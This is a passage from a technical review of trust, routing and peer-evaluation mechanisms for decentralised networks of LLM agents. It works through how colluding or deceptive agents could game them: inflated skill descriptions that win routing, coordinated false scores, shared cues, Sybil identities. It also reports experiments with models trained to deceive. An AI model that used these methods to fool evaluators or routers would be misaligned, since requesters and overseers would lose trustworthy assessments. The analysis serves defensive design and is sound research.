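Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(*i* and *j* on the same output) − P(*i*) × P(*j*).

If Δ is positive, the two scores occur together more often than they would by chance, and the rule treats them as matching. A 1 and a 2 may then count as agreement, so neither evaluator gains by altering its score. Shnayder and colleagues proved that no joint strategy pays more than honesty and that any strategy that ignores the output pays less. The operator needs only the sign of each Δ and can estimate it from the reports if there are enough tasks.

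These guarantees hold only if the tasks are alike and arrive in random order, and evaluators don't know which tasks they share. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that evaluators don't know who their partners are and therefore can't collude. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) applies the approach to federated learning and again assumes that reports on the different comparison tasks are independent. Shnayder and colleagues also exclude evaluators with an interest in the result, such as a reviewer who wants to send a restaurant more customers, so their guarantees don't cover an agent scoring a competitor.

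Using several tasks removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but colluders can still coordinate on a shared cue. Suppose an owner's evaluators say "good" whenever an output has an even number of characters. They always agree when they score the same output and agree half the time when they score different ones, so they earn 0.5 points, six times as much as the honest pair. Shnayder and colleagues warn of this weakness, which arises, for example, when students grade essays by length. In their analysis, honesty is safe only if the intended judgement earns more than any cue the evaluators could use instead.

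### A sharing rule without a gain from lying

Another approach is to make an evaluator's income independent of the scores it gives. *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations* (Carvalho and Larson, 2010) studies a group of agents that divides a reward by having each agent distribute a fixed number of points among the others. An agent's share depends only on the points it receives from the others, so it can't raise that share by lying. If four agents share $100 and each hands out 10 points, a point is worth $2.50.

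An evaluator also loses nothing by lying. If it gives all 10 points to an accomplice that deserved none, the accomplice gains $25 and can pay the evaluator part of it. Carvalho and Larson call the rule "extremely susceptible to collusions". Hitting time also gives a node no reason to rate carefully.

Carvalho and Larson's alternative asks each agent to predict how the group would rate each of the others, and adds a bonus for accurate predictions. They proved that it resists deals in which one agent pays another to lie, if the bonus has enough weight. By their formula, in a group of *n* agents, more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of the largest possible share must come from the bonus, which is three quarters for four agents and 99% for a hundred. Little of the reward then depends on the quality of anyone's work.

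### Stakes, and who does the detecting

A network can also require evaluators to put down a stake, or deposit. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × stake > gain from cheating.

If a false score brings in $50 and the network detects one false score in ten, the stake must exceed $500. If it detects one in a hundred, the stake must exceed $5,000.

This assumes that honest evaluators never lose their stakes. If they sometimes do, the chance of detection in the formula must be replaced by the difference between a cheat's chance of punishment and an honest evaluator's. That difference can be negative. Suppose the network takes the stake of any evaluator that disagrees with a second, honest one. With the percentages from Miller and colleagues' example, two honest evaluators disagree 37.5% of the time, but an evaluator that always says "good" disagrees with an honest one only 35% of the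 time. A larger stake would then make honesty even less attractive.

In an open network the evaluators are themselves nodes, so another evaluator's opinion is not enough to detect manipulated scores. Miller and colleagues note that paying a second tier of evaluators to rate the first creates the same problem in the second tier. Dasgupta and Ghosh offer a partial solution. If each task has even a small chance of including a trusted evaluator that scores honestly and does better than guessing, full effort and honesty become essentially the only equilibrium. The mechanism doesn't need to know which evaluator is the trusted one, but somebody must ensure that such evaluators exist and that colluders can't recognise them.

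Dasgupta and Ghosh reject random checks against the right answer because a requester would have to check too many scores. However, their evaluators have no stakes to lose. If an evaluator who could gain $50 by cheating would lose a stake of more than $5,000 when caught, checking one score in a hundred would be enough to deter them. But honest newcomers would also have to find the deposit, and the network would still depend on a checker that everyone trusts, much as EigenTrust depends on its pre-trusted nodes.

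### Tests with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on language models, using 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and models of 135 million to 405 billion parameters. Their participants answered questions instead of scoring other agents' work, so the results bear only indirectly on evaluators. A separate model, the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first on its own and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the improvement:

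score = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The expert does not need to be given the right answers and can be much weaker than the participants. In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy with an expert of only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly. Direct grading did worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

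The more detailed results vary widely. When the researchers ran an honest and a deceptive version of the same model, the honest one scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the models. The highest figure came with an expert larger than the participants, so a weak expert is not always the better choice. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore worked well in mathematics, where a requester can often check the answer without an evaluator, but poorly in the humanities, where a requester would need one most.

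The results also depended on how many participants deceived. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores punished a single deceiver but rewarded deception once there were two or more. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the scores still favoured honesty when two participants deceived and were mixed when three did. Qiu and colleagues proved their theorems only for a participant that deceives alone, and they describe collusion as an open problem. They also assumed in these tests that the expert was honest, whereas in an open network the expert would be another node. Their design includes a payment for honest experts, but they did not use it in the experiments. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's much stronger agents may deceive differently.

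### Evaluators trained on similar data

Even evaluators that never communicate may make the same mistakes. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) cites evidence of bias when an evaluator shares its architecture or training data with the model it judges. Two evaluators with similar training may likewise both mistake a confident tone for sound analysis. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) measures such overlap, among items with the same true label, as the share that both judges get right minus the product of the shares that each gets right. The result is zero if their errors are independent. If two judges are each right on 80% of these items and fail on the same ones, it is 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16.

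Payment for agreement can reward this overlap. Suppose half of all outputs are good and evaluators are right 80% of the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two evaluators with independent errors each earn 0.18 points per output, while two equally accurate copies of one model that make identical errors each earn 0.5. An evaluator that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, earns only 0.27 when paired with one of the copies. If most evaluators run the same model, an owner therefore earns more by running it too. The rule elicits honest reports from every evaluator in this example, but it pays the most accurate one less than the matching copies.

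Qiu and colleagues tested whether their method merely rewards similarity by mixing honest and deceptive versions of models from three developers. Small experts still distinguished the honest versions from the deceptive ones well. This counts against the simplest form of the worry, but the experiment did not vary how much training data the models shared. Their theorem for participants with differing beliefs requires a large pool whose beliefs are drawn independently from the same population. Adding more copies of the same few models enlarges the pool but doesn't make its beliefs independent.

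## Experiments with beacon-based selection

An evaluator can score work only after a requester has chosen an agent to do it. When choosing, the requester may know little about a candidate beyond its description of itself. Experiments with two related systems, Symphony (August 2025) and Symphony-Coord (2026), test how well beacons work when those descriptions are honest. Other researchers have studied the effects of false descriptions.

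### Symphony

Symphony runs small language models on consumer hardware. A shared ledger records each agent's skills, availability and past contributions under a cryptographic address. When a user submits a task, several planning agents each split it into subtasks differently, then broadcast a beacon describing each subtask's requirements. Every agent that receives the beacon compares these requirements with a list of its own skills and returns a match score between 0 and 1. The agent with the highest score gets the subtask and passes its output to the agent assigned the next one.

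Each plan produces an answer, and the system adds up the votes for each answer. The weight of a plan's vote is the average match score of the agents that carried it out. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two plans answer "No" with weights of 1.0 and 0.9, and a third answers "Yes" with a weight of 0.92, so "No" wins by 1.9 to 0.92.

The agents report these weights themselves, and the weights measure how well their skills fit the subtasks, not how likely the answer is to be right. If the agents that produced the two "No" answers had reported only 0.5 and 0.4, a single plan whose agents all claimed 1.0 would have outvoted them.

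Wang and colleagues tested Symphony with three agents on 138 reasoning puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard collection and 83 questions from mathematics competitions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the puzzles rose from 73% alone to 86% with Symphony, and its accuracy on the mathematics questions rose from 17% to 25%. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 6.0% alone to 3.6% with Symphony.

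Choosing agents by match score instead of at random added about 4 points on the puzzles (five or six more right answers out of 138) and at most 2.2 points on the mathematics. All the agents were honest, so a requester that ignored the match scores would have done almost as well on these tests.

### How Symphony-Coord chooses an agent

Guan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Symphony-Coord*, added a router that learns from results. It chooses in two stages. Stage 1 gives each available agent a score:

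score = *w*₁ × match + *w*₂ × past success + *w*₃ × reliability.

The match compares the subtask's text with the text of the agent's declared skills. Past success is the agent's long-run success rate, and reliability reflects recent errors, timeouts and badly formatted answers. The operator sets the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃. The router keeps the *L* highest-scoring agents, where *L* is usually three.

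Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and four agents are available for the data-analysis task.

| Agent | Match | Past success | Reliability | Stage 1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| D (a newcomer) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With *L* = 3, the router drops D. Stage 2 then chooses among A, B and C with LinUCB, a rule that other researchers had used to recommend news articles:

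score = x·θ + β√(xᵀA⁻¹x).

The list x holds six values: a constant 1 and the agent's match with the subtask, current load, latency (response time), reputation and availability. The list θ holds the weight that the router has learned for each value. The router multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results to get x·θ, the estimated reward from this agent.

The rest of the formula is a bonus for uncertainty. The table A accumulates the facts about agents chosen in the past. Its inverse, A⁻¹, shrinks for facts that the router has often seen vary, so an agent that resembles past choices gets a small bonus. β controls how strongly the router favours unfamiliar cases.

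In the example, the learned weights are 0.1 for the constant, 0.4 for match, −0.2 for load, −0.2 for latency, 0.5 for reputation and 0.1 for availability, with β = 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, A⁻¹ is diagonal, with one entry per fact: 0.01 for the constant and for availability, 0.02 for match and for reputation, 0.04 for latency and 0.25 for load. The load entry is the largest because the router has rarely used a busy agent.

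| Agent | Match | Load | Latency | Reputation | Expected reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Agent A's expected reward is 0.1 + 0.36 − 0.16 − 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.1 = 0.70, and its bonus is 0.5 × √0.219 = 0.23. C has the highest expected reward, but the router picks A because the router has little data on how busy agents perform. When the result arrives, the router adds A's facts to the table and recalculates the weights. If A did well, a heavy load will count less against the next busy agent.

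All agents share one set of weights, so the router learns how much reputation or load matters in general and can tell agents apart only by their individual figures. A newcomer gets no bonus for being new. Each agent's past success is also a single figure, so success at arithmetic counts when the router chooses an agent for a medical question.

Guan and colleagues prove that the router's average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best agent, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* choices, so four times as many choices should halve it. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the six facts plus random noise, that feedback arrives immediately and that Stage 1 never drops the best agent. In one of their tests, where Stage 1 kept three of 20 agents, it dropped the best agent 19% of the time.

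### Benchmark results

Guan and colleagues compared Symphony-Coord with several ways of prompting a single agent and with other multi-agent systems on GSM8K (school mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard and MedicalQA (questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam). The strongest competing systems were MetaGPT (which assigns fixed roles), AFLOW (which searches for a good sequence of steps) and GPTSwarm (which adjusts the links between agents). In the MedicalQA component tests, the researchers ran the router on 200 questions to gather initial data, trained it on 300 more, then froze it and tested it on another 100. The table gives average accuracy across the three benchmarks, with the best single-agent method and the best competing system for each model.

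| Model | Single agent | Best rival system | Symphony-Coord | Lead over rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.7% | 82.0% (GPTSwarm) | 83.0% | 1.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 57.2% | 77.3% (AFLOW) | 82.0% | 4.7 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 58.2% | 76.7% (GPTSwarm) | 81.2% | 4.5 points |

Symphony-Coord's gain over single agents is more than 20 points for every model. Its lead over rival systems is less certain. In nine comparisons, each of one model on one benchmark, it beat every rival in five, tied in one and lost in three. With 100 questions and accuracy near 85%, chance typically moves a result by three or four points. The benchmarks are also old, dating from 2021 to 2023, and the models tested are well behind today's best, which would leave a router less room for improvement on such questions.

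To find out where the gain came from, Guan and colleagues removed parts of the system and repeated the MedicalQA test. The full system scored 86%, compared with 79% without Stage 1 and 77% when it always took the top agent from Stage 1 instead of using LinUCB. Choosing agents at random, without splitting the task, gave 52%, almost the same as a single agent's 51%. Using several agents therefore helped little without a method for choosing among them or dividing the work.

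Learning may explain only part of the full system's rise from 55% on its first 200 questions to 86% in the test. A version that split tasks but always used the same agent, and so could not learn which agent to choose, also rose, from 50% to 69%. A single agent scored almost the same in both phases, so easier test questions probably do not explain the improvement.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the value of reputation. During training, the entry in A⁻¹ for match fell by 61%, while the entry for reputation fell by only 1.5%, so the router's estimate of how much weight to give reputation remained almost as uncertain as it had been near the start. The test agents may not have differed enough in reputation to reduce that uncertainty further.

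Continued learning helped when conditions changed. In one simulation, based on the recorded speed and failure rates of five real models, a previously strong agent deteriorated. The router that kept learning returned acceptable responses 89% of the time before the change and 84% after it, and took 69 steps to recover. A router with frozen weights fell from 90% to 17% and never recovered. In another test, the questions switched from medicine to mathematics and back. Accuracy dropped after each switch but recovered within a few hundred questions, rising from 69% to 77% on mathematics.

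### Where a dishonest agent could enter

None of these tests included an agent that lied or colluded. The deteriorating agent came closest, but its failures were visible. A response counted as acceptable if it arrived without an error and in the right format, sometimes within a time limit, so a wrong answer that met these conditions would have passed.

An agent can manipulate selection by changing how it describes its own skills. In the worked example, if D rewrites its description to copy the wording of typical data-analysis requests, its match rises from 0.60 to 1.00. Its Stage 1 score becomes 0.75, so it replaces C, the agent with the highest expected reward. The same match score counts again in Stage 2. If D is idle and answers instantly because it does little work, its expected reward is 0.85 and its bonus is 0.11. Its total of 0.96 is higher than A's, so D gets the job despite a reputation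 of only 0.50.

A network could give less weight to these descriptions. When Guan and colleagues removed match from Stage 1 but kept it in Stage 2, accuracy on MedicalQA fell from 86% to 80%. That is a moderate loss for keeping the descriptions out of Stage 1, but the remaining figures, past success and reliability, depend on honest records.

The reward is another weak point. By default, Symphony-Coord runs each subtask three times and takes a majority vote, one of the simplest ways to combine answers. Each run then earns

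reward = 1 if valid + bonus if it agrees with the vote − penalty for slowness.

If colluders produce two of the three runs, they can decide the vote. With an agreement bonus of 0.5 and equal speed, each colluder earns 1.5 for giving the same false answer, while an honest run earns 1. Over time, the router will favour agents whose figures resemble the colluders'. The theorem about shrinking shortfalls does not prevent this, because it applies to the reward, not to whether the answers are true.

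Guan and colleagues warn that agreement can mislead the router even without collusion, when several agents share the same error. They suggest checking answers with software tests, retrieval or human audits, and reducing the agreement bonus when answers become too uniform. Their reward can also include a term for correctness when the right answers are known. Every run on a task receives the same term, based on whether the voted answer is right, so an agent that correctly disagrees with a wrong majority gets the same penalty as the majority and also misses the agreement bonus. Over many tasks, the term can still steer the router away from agents that often take part in votes that produce wrong answers.

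The router must also be honest. The agents work independently, but for each task one router sends the beacons, draws up the shortlist, counts the votes and updates the weights. Guan and colleagues describe this as decentralised execution with coordination local to the task, so the system is only partly decentralised. Newer designs such as *ABCoord* (2026), modelled on how honey bees forage, aim to do without central control. A requester could instead run its own router, but the router in these tests had hundreds of questions to learn from, and an occasional requester would have far fewer.

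### A market for lemons

False claims can also drive out honest agents. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets where buyers cannot judge quality. A buyer who can't tell a sound used car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only an average price. Owners of sound cars then withdraw, which lowers the average quality and so lowers the price further.

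In the protocols agents use today, a listing shows that an agent offers a skill but not how often it succeeds. Mittal proves that such listings cannot distinguish good agents from bad if they cost nothing and nobody checks them. If one description earned more trust than another, any agent could adopt it for free, so the difference could not last. Every agent then receives the same average trust, and none has a reason to spend money on becoming more reliable.

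Errors compound when agents delegate to each other. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final result is right about 61% of the time (0.85³). By Mittal's formula, catching and correcting half the errors at each step would raise each agent's effective reliability to 92.5% and the chain's to about 79%. But someone would have to recognise the errors, and agents trained on similar data may all miss the same ones.

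Mittal proposes a "Trust Layer" on top of existing protocols. An agent would publish its success rate on a named benchmark, the conditions in which it performs worse, its software version and an expiry date, rather than just listing a skill. Requesters could set test tasks with known answers or rely on signed test results from third parties, recorded publicly so that others could repeat the tests. Each agent would also build a reputation, but if its underlying model changed, the old evidence would no longer count.

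This works only if proof of quality is affordable for a good agent and too expensive for a bad one. Let *g* be the gain from being taken for a reliable agent, *h* the cost of proof to an agent that really is reliable, and *c* the extra cost to an unreliable agent of faking it. Proof separates the two types if

*h* ≤ *g* < *h* + *c*.

If being trusted is worth $50 and an honest agent can pass the tests for $10, faking a pass must cost more than $50 in total.

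Reputation can provide part of the deterrent to cheating. Mittal estimates that a cheat stands to lose future business worth about *pg*δ/(1 − δ), where *p* is the chance of detection in each period, *g* is the gain from cheating, and δ is the value of the next period relative to the present. With δ = 0.9, the loss exceeds the gain only if the chance of detection is above 11%. Whitewashing defeats this deterrent because it lets a cheat return under a new identity.

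An accompanying simulation assumed 55% reliability for bad agents and 92% for good ones. When claims were free, the reliability requesters obtained fell to 55% within a few rounds. When faking proof cost one and a half times the gain, it stayed near 92%. Mittal presents the simulation as an illustration of the theorems, not as evidence about real networks.

The theorem about collapse also assumes that requesters have no test results or records of past work to consult, so it applies to networks that rely on advertisements alone. The model treats false claims as deliberate, although Mittal notes that a language model may misjudge its own ability. Tests can expose such a mistake, which penalties cannot deter. The proposal does not solve the problems of collusion between an agent and its tester, Sybil identities, or tasks without repeatable tests.

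### Choosing by false claims

A requester that relies on false claims can do worse than one that chooses at random. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, while three exaggerated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45. Over 100 tasks, a router that chose the highest claim picked an exaggerator every time and obtained average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for random choice. A router given each agent's true quality obtained 0.95.

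The result depends on how far agents can exaggerate. An agent with a true quality of 0.55 has to overstate its quality by at least 0.40 to compete with an honest agent at 0.95. If exaggeration is limited to 0.10, only an agent at 0.85 or better can win, which is still well above average. Prakash varied the share of dishonest agents, the size of their exaggerations and the number of agents. Believing the claims was worse than random choice in 10 of the 36 combinations, mostly where at least 30% of agents exaggerated by a moderate or large amount. In an open network, an attacker can reach that share by adding identities, and nothing limits the exaggeration.

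A small test with real models gave weaker evidence. Prakash used Claude Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku, and a version of Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences. The restricted version claimed the highest quality, so it received all ten tasks. Its average mark was 8.90 out of 10, against 9.30 for random choice. But always choosing Sonnet, the best model, did no better than random choice. Sonnet also did the marking, and ten tasks are too few to establish much about a difference of 0.4 marks.

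Prakash recommends labelling each quality score by its source: the agent itself, the requester's software, a trusted third party or an outside benchmark. A router could then ignore the agents' own claims. The strong result for verified scores doesn't test this remedy, because the simulation gave the router the true values and Prakash did not build a system for verifying scores.

### A colluding clique in AgentRank-UC

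Agents can also be ranked by what happens when others use them. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose AgentRank-UC, which calculates two scores in much the same way as EigenTrust. A usage score, *x*, follows how often agents call each other. A competence score, *y*, gives more weight to calls with successful, high-quality results and less to slow, expensive or risky ones. The final ranking is proportional to

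*xᵖ* × *y*¹⁻ᵖ,

where *p* is between 0 and 1. At *p* = 1 only usage counts, and at *p* = 0 only competence. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a popular but incompetent agent cannot make up for its weakness as easily as it could with an ordinary average.

The researchers simulated a clique of 5 to 10 colluding agents that called each other often. The colluders succeeded only about half the time and were slightly slower and riskier than average. After 36 rounds, they measured the clique's share of all ranking points and the true competence of the ten highest-ranked agents outside it. The ranges cover three types of task.

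| Ranking method | Clique's share | Competence of the top ten others |
|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 14–17% | 0.77–0.83 |
| AgentRank-UC | 11–12% | 0.81–0.85 |
| Competence only | 8–9% | 0.82–0.86 |
| Plain success rate | 6–7% | 0.87–0.88 |

AgentRank-UC resisted the clique better than usage alone, but competence alone, measured as the plain success rate, resisted it best. If the network had 100 agents, as in the other experiments, equal shares would have given the clique only 5 to 10%. The success rate did so well partly because the simulation produced plenty of accurate results. Krishanamachari and Rajesh treat this measure as an ideal that a real network could not reach.

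The colluders in this simulation increased the number of calls but did not falsify the results, so the competence score still reflected each agent's true ability. Real colluders could report every call to an accomplice as a success. The proposed reporting system requires signatures, lets the called agent confirm the number of calls, and audits 1 to 5% of the reported relationships. An accomplice would readily confirm the calls, so the audits are the main defence, but the simulation did not test them.

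The accompanying theorem gives little protection. If the walker follows calls with probability α and otherwise jumps to a starting distribution that gives the clique a share *v*, the clique's usage share can reach α + (1 − α)*v*, which is 86.5% when α = 0.85 and *v* = 0.10. For the combined ranking, Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove a limit that assumes collusion leaves competence scores unchanged, so it does not apply if the colluders also falsify results. With 100 agents, equal starting shares, *p* = 0.5 and a competence share of 8% for the clique, their formula guarantees only that the clique holds less than about 88% of the ranking.

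## Experiments in which peers score each other's outputs

Researchers have also tested evaluators that, unlike the colluders in the AgentRank-UC simulation, lie about the quality of the work itself. Most of the defences concern how a network combines several evaluators' scores into one.

### Combining scores

Suppose three honest evaluators score an answer at 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, and two colluders both give it 1.0. The mean is 0.76. Any evaluator can shift the mean, and a more extreme score shifts it further. The median is 0.62, up from 0.60 without the colluders, but they can't push it above the highest honest score. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, is 0.74 because one colluder's score remains.

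If a third colluder replaces the evaluator that gave 0.62, the median rises to 1.0 and the mean to 0.84. The median therefore resists a dishonest minority better than the mean does, but a dishonest majority controls it. Its resistance also depends on how closely the honest evaluators agree. If their scores were 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, two colluders could raise the median from 0.60 to 0.90.

A small panel usually scores each answer, so colluders can hold a majority on the panel even if they are a minority in the network. If 30% of evaluators collude and panels are chosen at random, colluders hold a majority on 16% of five-member panels. With 15 members, that falls to 5%, but each answer then needs three times as many evaluations.

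Evaluators often score several qualities at once, such as accuracy and logic. Each evaluation is then a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. The geometric median is the point z that minimises

‖z − A₁‖ + ‖z − A₂‖ + … + ‖z − Aₙ‖,

where Aₖ is evaluator *k*'s list of scores and the bars stand for straight-line distance. With only one quality, this is the ordinary median. In effect, each evaluator pulls the result towards its own point, and a distant point pulls no harder than a near one. Suppose three honest evaluators give an answer 12 out of 20 for accuracy and 8 for logic, while two colluders give it 20 for both. The mean is 15.2 for accuracy and 12.8 for logic. The geometric median stays at 12 and 8, because three evaluators pull harder than two.

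### DecentLLMs

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, present a system called DecentLLMs. ("Byzantine" nodes are ones that may fail or lie in any way.) Earlier systems put one leader's answer to a vote, so a dishonest leader could cause delays and a mediocre answer could win. In DecentLLMs, several "worker" agents answer the same question at once. Each evaluator marks every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria: whether it contradicts known facts, invents facts, follows the instructions, fits the context and reasons logically. The system then combines each answer's marks using the geometric median and selects the answer with the best result.

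Jo and Park tested the defence on one multiple-choice question, with nine honest workers and one dishonest worker. Dishonest workers in these tests inserted advertisements and changed numbers in their answers. Eight honest evaluators ran models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jo and Park then added, one at a time, colluding evaluators who each gave the dishonest worker full marks and everyone else zero. With up to six colluders, the system still selected a correct answer. With seven, it selected the dishonest worker's answer, although the colluders made up 7 of the 15 evaluators.

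Jo and Park attribute the failure to the theoretical limit of the geometric median, but the total marks they list allow a comparison with simpler rules. On this question, the mean would have withstood five colluders and failed at six, so the geometric median tolerated only one more. The ordinary median of the totals would have withstood all seven, with 66 for the best honest answer and 39 for the dishonest one. The geometric median probably failed because seven identical evaluations all pull it in the same direction, whereas the eight honest evaluators disagree about an answer's faults and partly cancel each other out.

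The honest evaluators also made mistakes, ranking a wrong answer fourth out of ten with 83 points and giving a correct one only 56. Over 100 questions, DecentLLMs selected the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 64% and 50% for two leader-based voting rules. Jo and Park estimated the latter two figures by assuming which answer the leader would have proposed. The dishonest worker's answer was easy to recognise. Jo and Park warn that colluders would have more influence if honest evaluators disagreed widely and some of them gave a dishonest answer high marks.

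### Proof of Quality

In networks that sell answers from language models, Proof of Quality has a panel of small evaluator models score each answer, and the score determines the payment. It does this because proving cryptographically that a large model ran correctly is slow and takes a lot of computation. Tian and colleagues simulated evaluators that falsify scores to change these payments. Five language models produced 2,000 answers and summaries, and three evaluators from a pool of five scored each one from 0 to 10. Each dishonest evaluator either added random noise, occasionally changed a score by a large amount, lowered every score (sabotage) or raised every score (boosting).

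The table shows how much the average payment for answers changed when four of the five evaluators were dishonest.

| Attack | Mean | Median | Trust-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Sabotage | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Boosting | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The median did better than the mean against scattered errors but worse when the dishonest evaluators all skewed their scores in the same direction. With four dishonest evaluators out of five, every panel of three contains at least two of them. The median then usually discards the honest score, if there is one, while the mean gives it a third of the weight. The trimmed mean gave the same results as the median, since removing the highest and lowest of three scores leaves only the middle one.

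The trust-weighted mean should have given dishonest evaluators less influence over time. After each round, an evaluator's weight changes as follows:

new weight = old weight × (1 + λ(0.5 − *d*)).

Here *d* is the gap between the evaluator's score and the consensus, as a share of the 10-point scale, and λ sets the speed of learning. An evaluator loses trust only if its score differs from the consensus by more than 5 points. Without attackers, the least accurate evaluator differed by 2.1 points on average and the others by about 1. Tian and colleagues observe that such small gaps can push many weights to the permitted maximum, which turns the weighted mean into an ordinary mean. A stricter threshold would not help against a dishonest majority, because the honest evaluators would be the ones whose scores differ from the consensus.

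The median helped more against an evaluator that was honest but wrong. One of the five evaluators tended to prefer worse answers, and its scores had a correlation of −0.49 with quality, which the researchers measured by overlap with a reference answer. With no attackers, the median of all five evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.75 with quality, compared with 0.58 for the mean. All the evaluators had the reference answers, which evaluators in an open network usually would not.

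No rule for combining scores can correct a fault that most of the scores share. In a follow-up, *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a score from six components, including an answer's structure, its meaning, its fit with the question and the level of agreement among evaluators. This composite correlated at only 0.51 with quality, while the best single evaluator reached 0.75. Two components correlated negatively with quality: fit with the question (−0.44) and agreement (−0.38). Both were strongly misleading for question answering but slightly helpful for summaries. After the researchers removed the unreliable components and adjusted the weights, the composite matched or beat the best evaluator. But they could identify those components only because they had reference answers.

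### Fortytwo

Evaluators can avoid numerical scores altogether by saying which of two answers is better. In the system that Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe, every node answers the question and then compares random pairs of other nodes' answers, with a short explanation of each choice. The system combines the choices using the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking from paired comparisons, such as the results of matches. It gives each answer a strength π such that

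P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

An answer with strength 3 should therefore win three quarters of its comparisons with an answer of strength 1. The system finds the strengths that best fit all the choices, giving more weight to choices by high-reputation nodes, and selects the strongest answer. A node's reputation depends on how often its choices match the final ranking and how often its own answers win.

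About 35 nodes, running copies of three models, answered 198 graduate-level science questions. They scored 85.9% with peer ranking and 68.7% with a simple majority vote. Larin and colleagues then made some nodes rank answers randomly or adversarially, and accuracy stayed above 70% when up to 30% of nodes did so. That is usable, but an accuracy just above 70% would be little better than the majority vote's score without attackers.

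Fortytwo also looks for nodes that favour each other. For nodes *i* and *j*, it calculates *c*, the share of their common rounds in which *i* ranked *j*'s answer in the top half. If rankings were random, *c* would be about 0.51 in a network of 35 nodes. The threshold for suspicion is usually 1.2 times the expected value, or 0.62 here. Above it,

adjusted weight = weight × exp(−λ(*c* − threshold)),

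where λ is typically between 10 and 20. If *i* ranks *j* in the top half every time, a λ of 10 leaves only 2% of the weight.

Colluders could escape this penalty by favouring each other in only 60% of rounds. Honest nodes could also trigger it, because careful evaluators will almost always rank a node in the top half if it gives better answers than most. Comparing each evaluator's opinion of a node with other evaluators' opinions would reduce this problem, though not if most of them were colluding.

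Larin and colleagues measured how much several other parts of the system contributed. Removing the written explanations lowered accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, and removing the weights based on ranking performance lowered it by 1.7. They did not test the collusion penalty this way. In separate simulations of costs and rewards, running several colluding identities was never profitable when λ was above 10, provided that passing the entry tests cost far more than operating a node afterwards.

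### OpenCLAW-Nexus

Peers can evaluate models as well as answers. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), nodes train a shared image classifier by federated learning, in which each node trains the model on its own images and sends the others only the resulting update. A dishonest node can send an update that makes the model worse, so at least three evaluators check whether each update improves the model's accuracy, using different parts of a public set of 5,000 labelled images.

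The evaluators' majority verdict, success or failure, goes into a version of the Beta score that gradually discounts old results. Each node has a separate reputation in each domain, for example 0.85 for images and 0.42 for language. The network uses these reputations to choose which nodes will train, to weight their updates and to count votes on whether to accept the new model. For the updates,

weight = (training examples × reputation) / (sum of the same product over all chosen nodes).

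In a test with 20% unreliable nodes, honest nodes' reputations rose above 0.85 and unreliable nodes' fell below 0.40. The two groups took about 50 rounds to separate, and during those rounds the method performed about as well as ordinary averaging. With reputations of 0.85 and 0.40 and equal amounts of data, the unreliable nodes' share of the weight falls from 20% to about 11%.

When 20% of nodes reversed their updates to damage the model, its final accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 77.3% without attackers. FLTrust, which relies on a central server, reached 73.1%, and the best decentralised alternative reached 71.4%. Most of the figures come from single runs, so Jia and colleagues draw no conclusion from such small differences.

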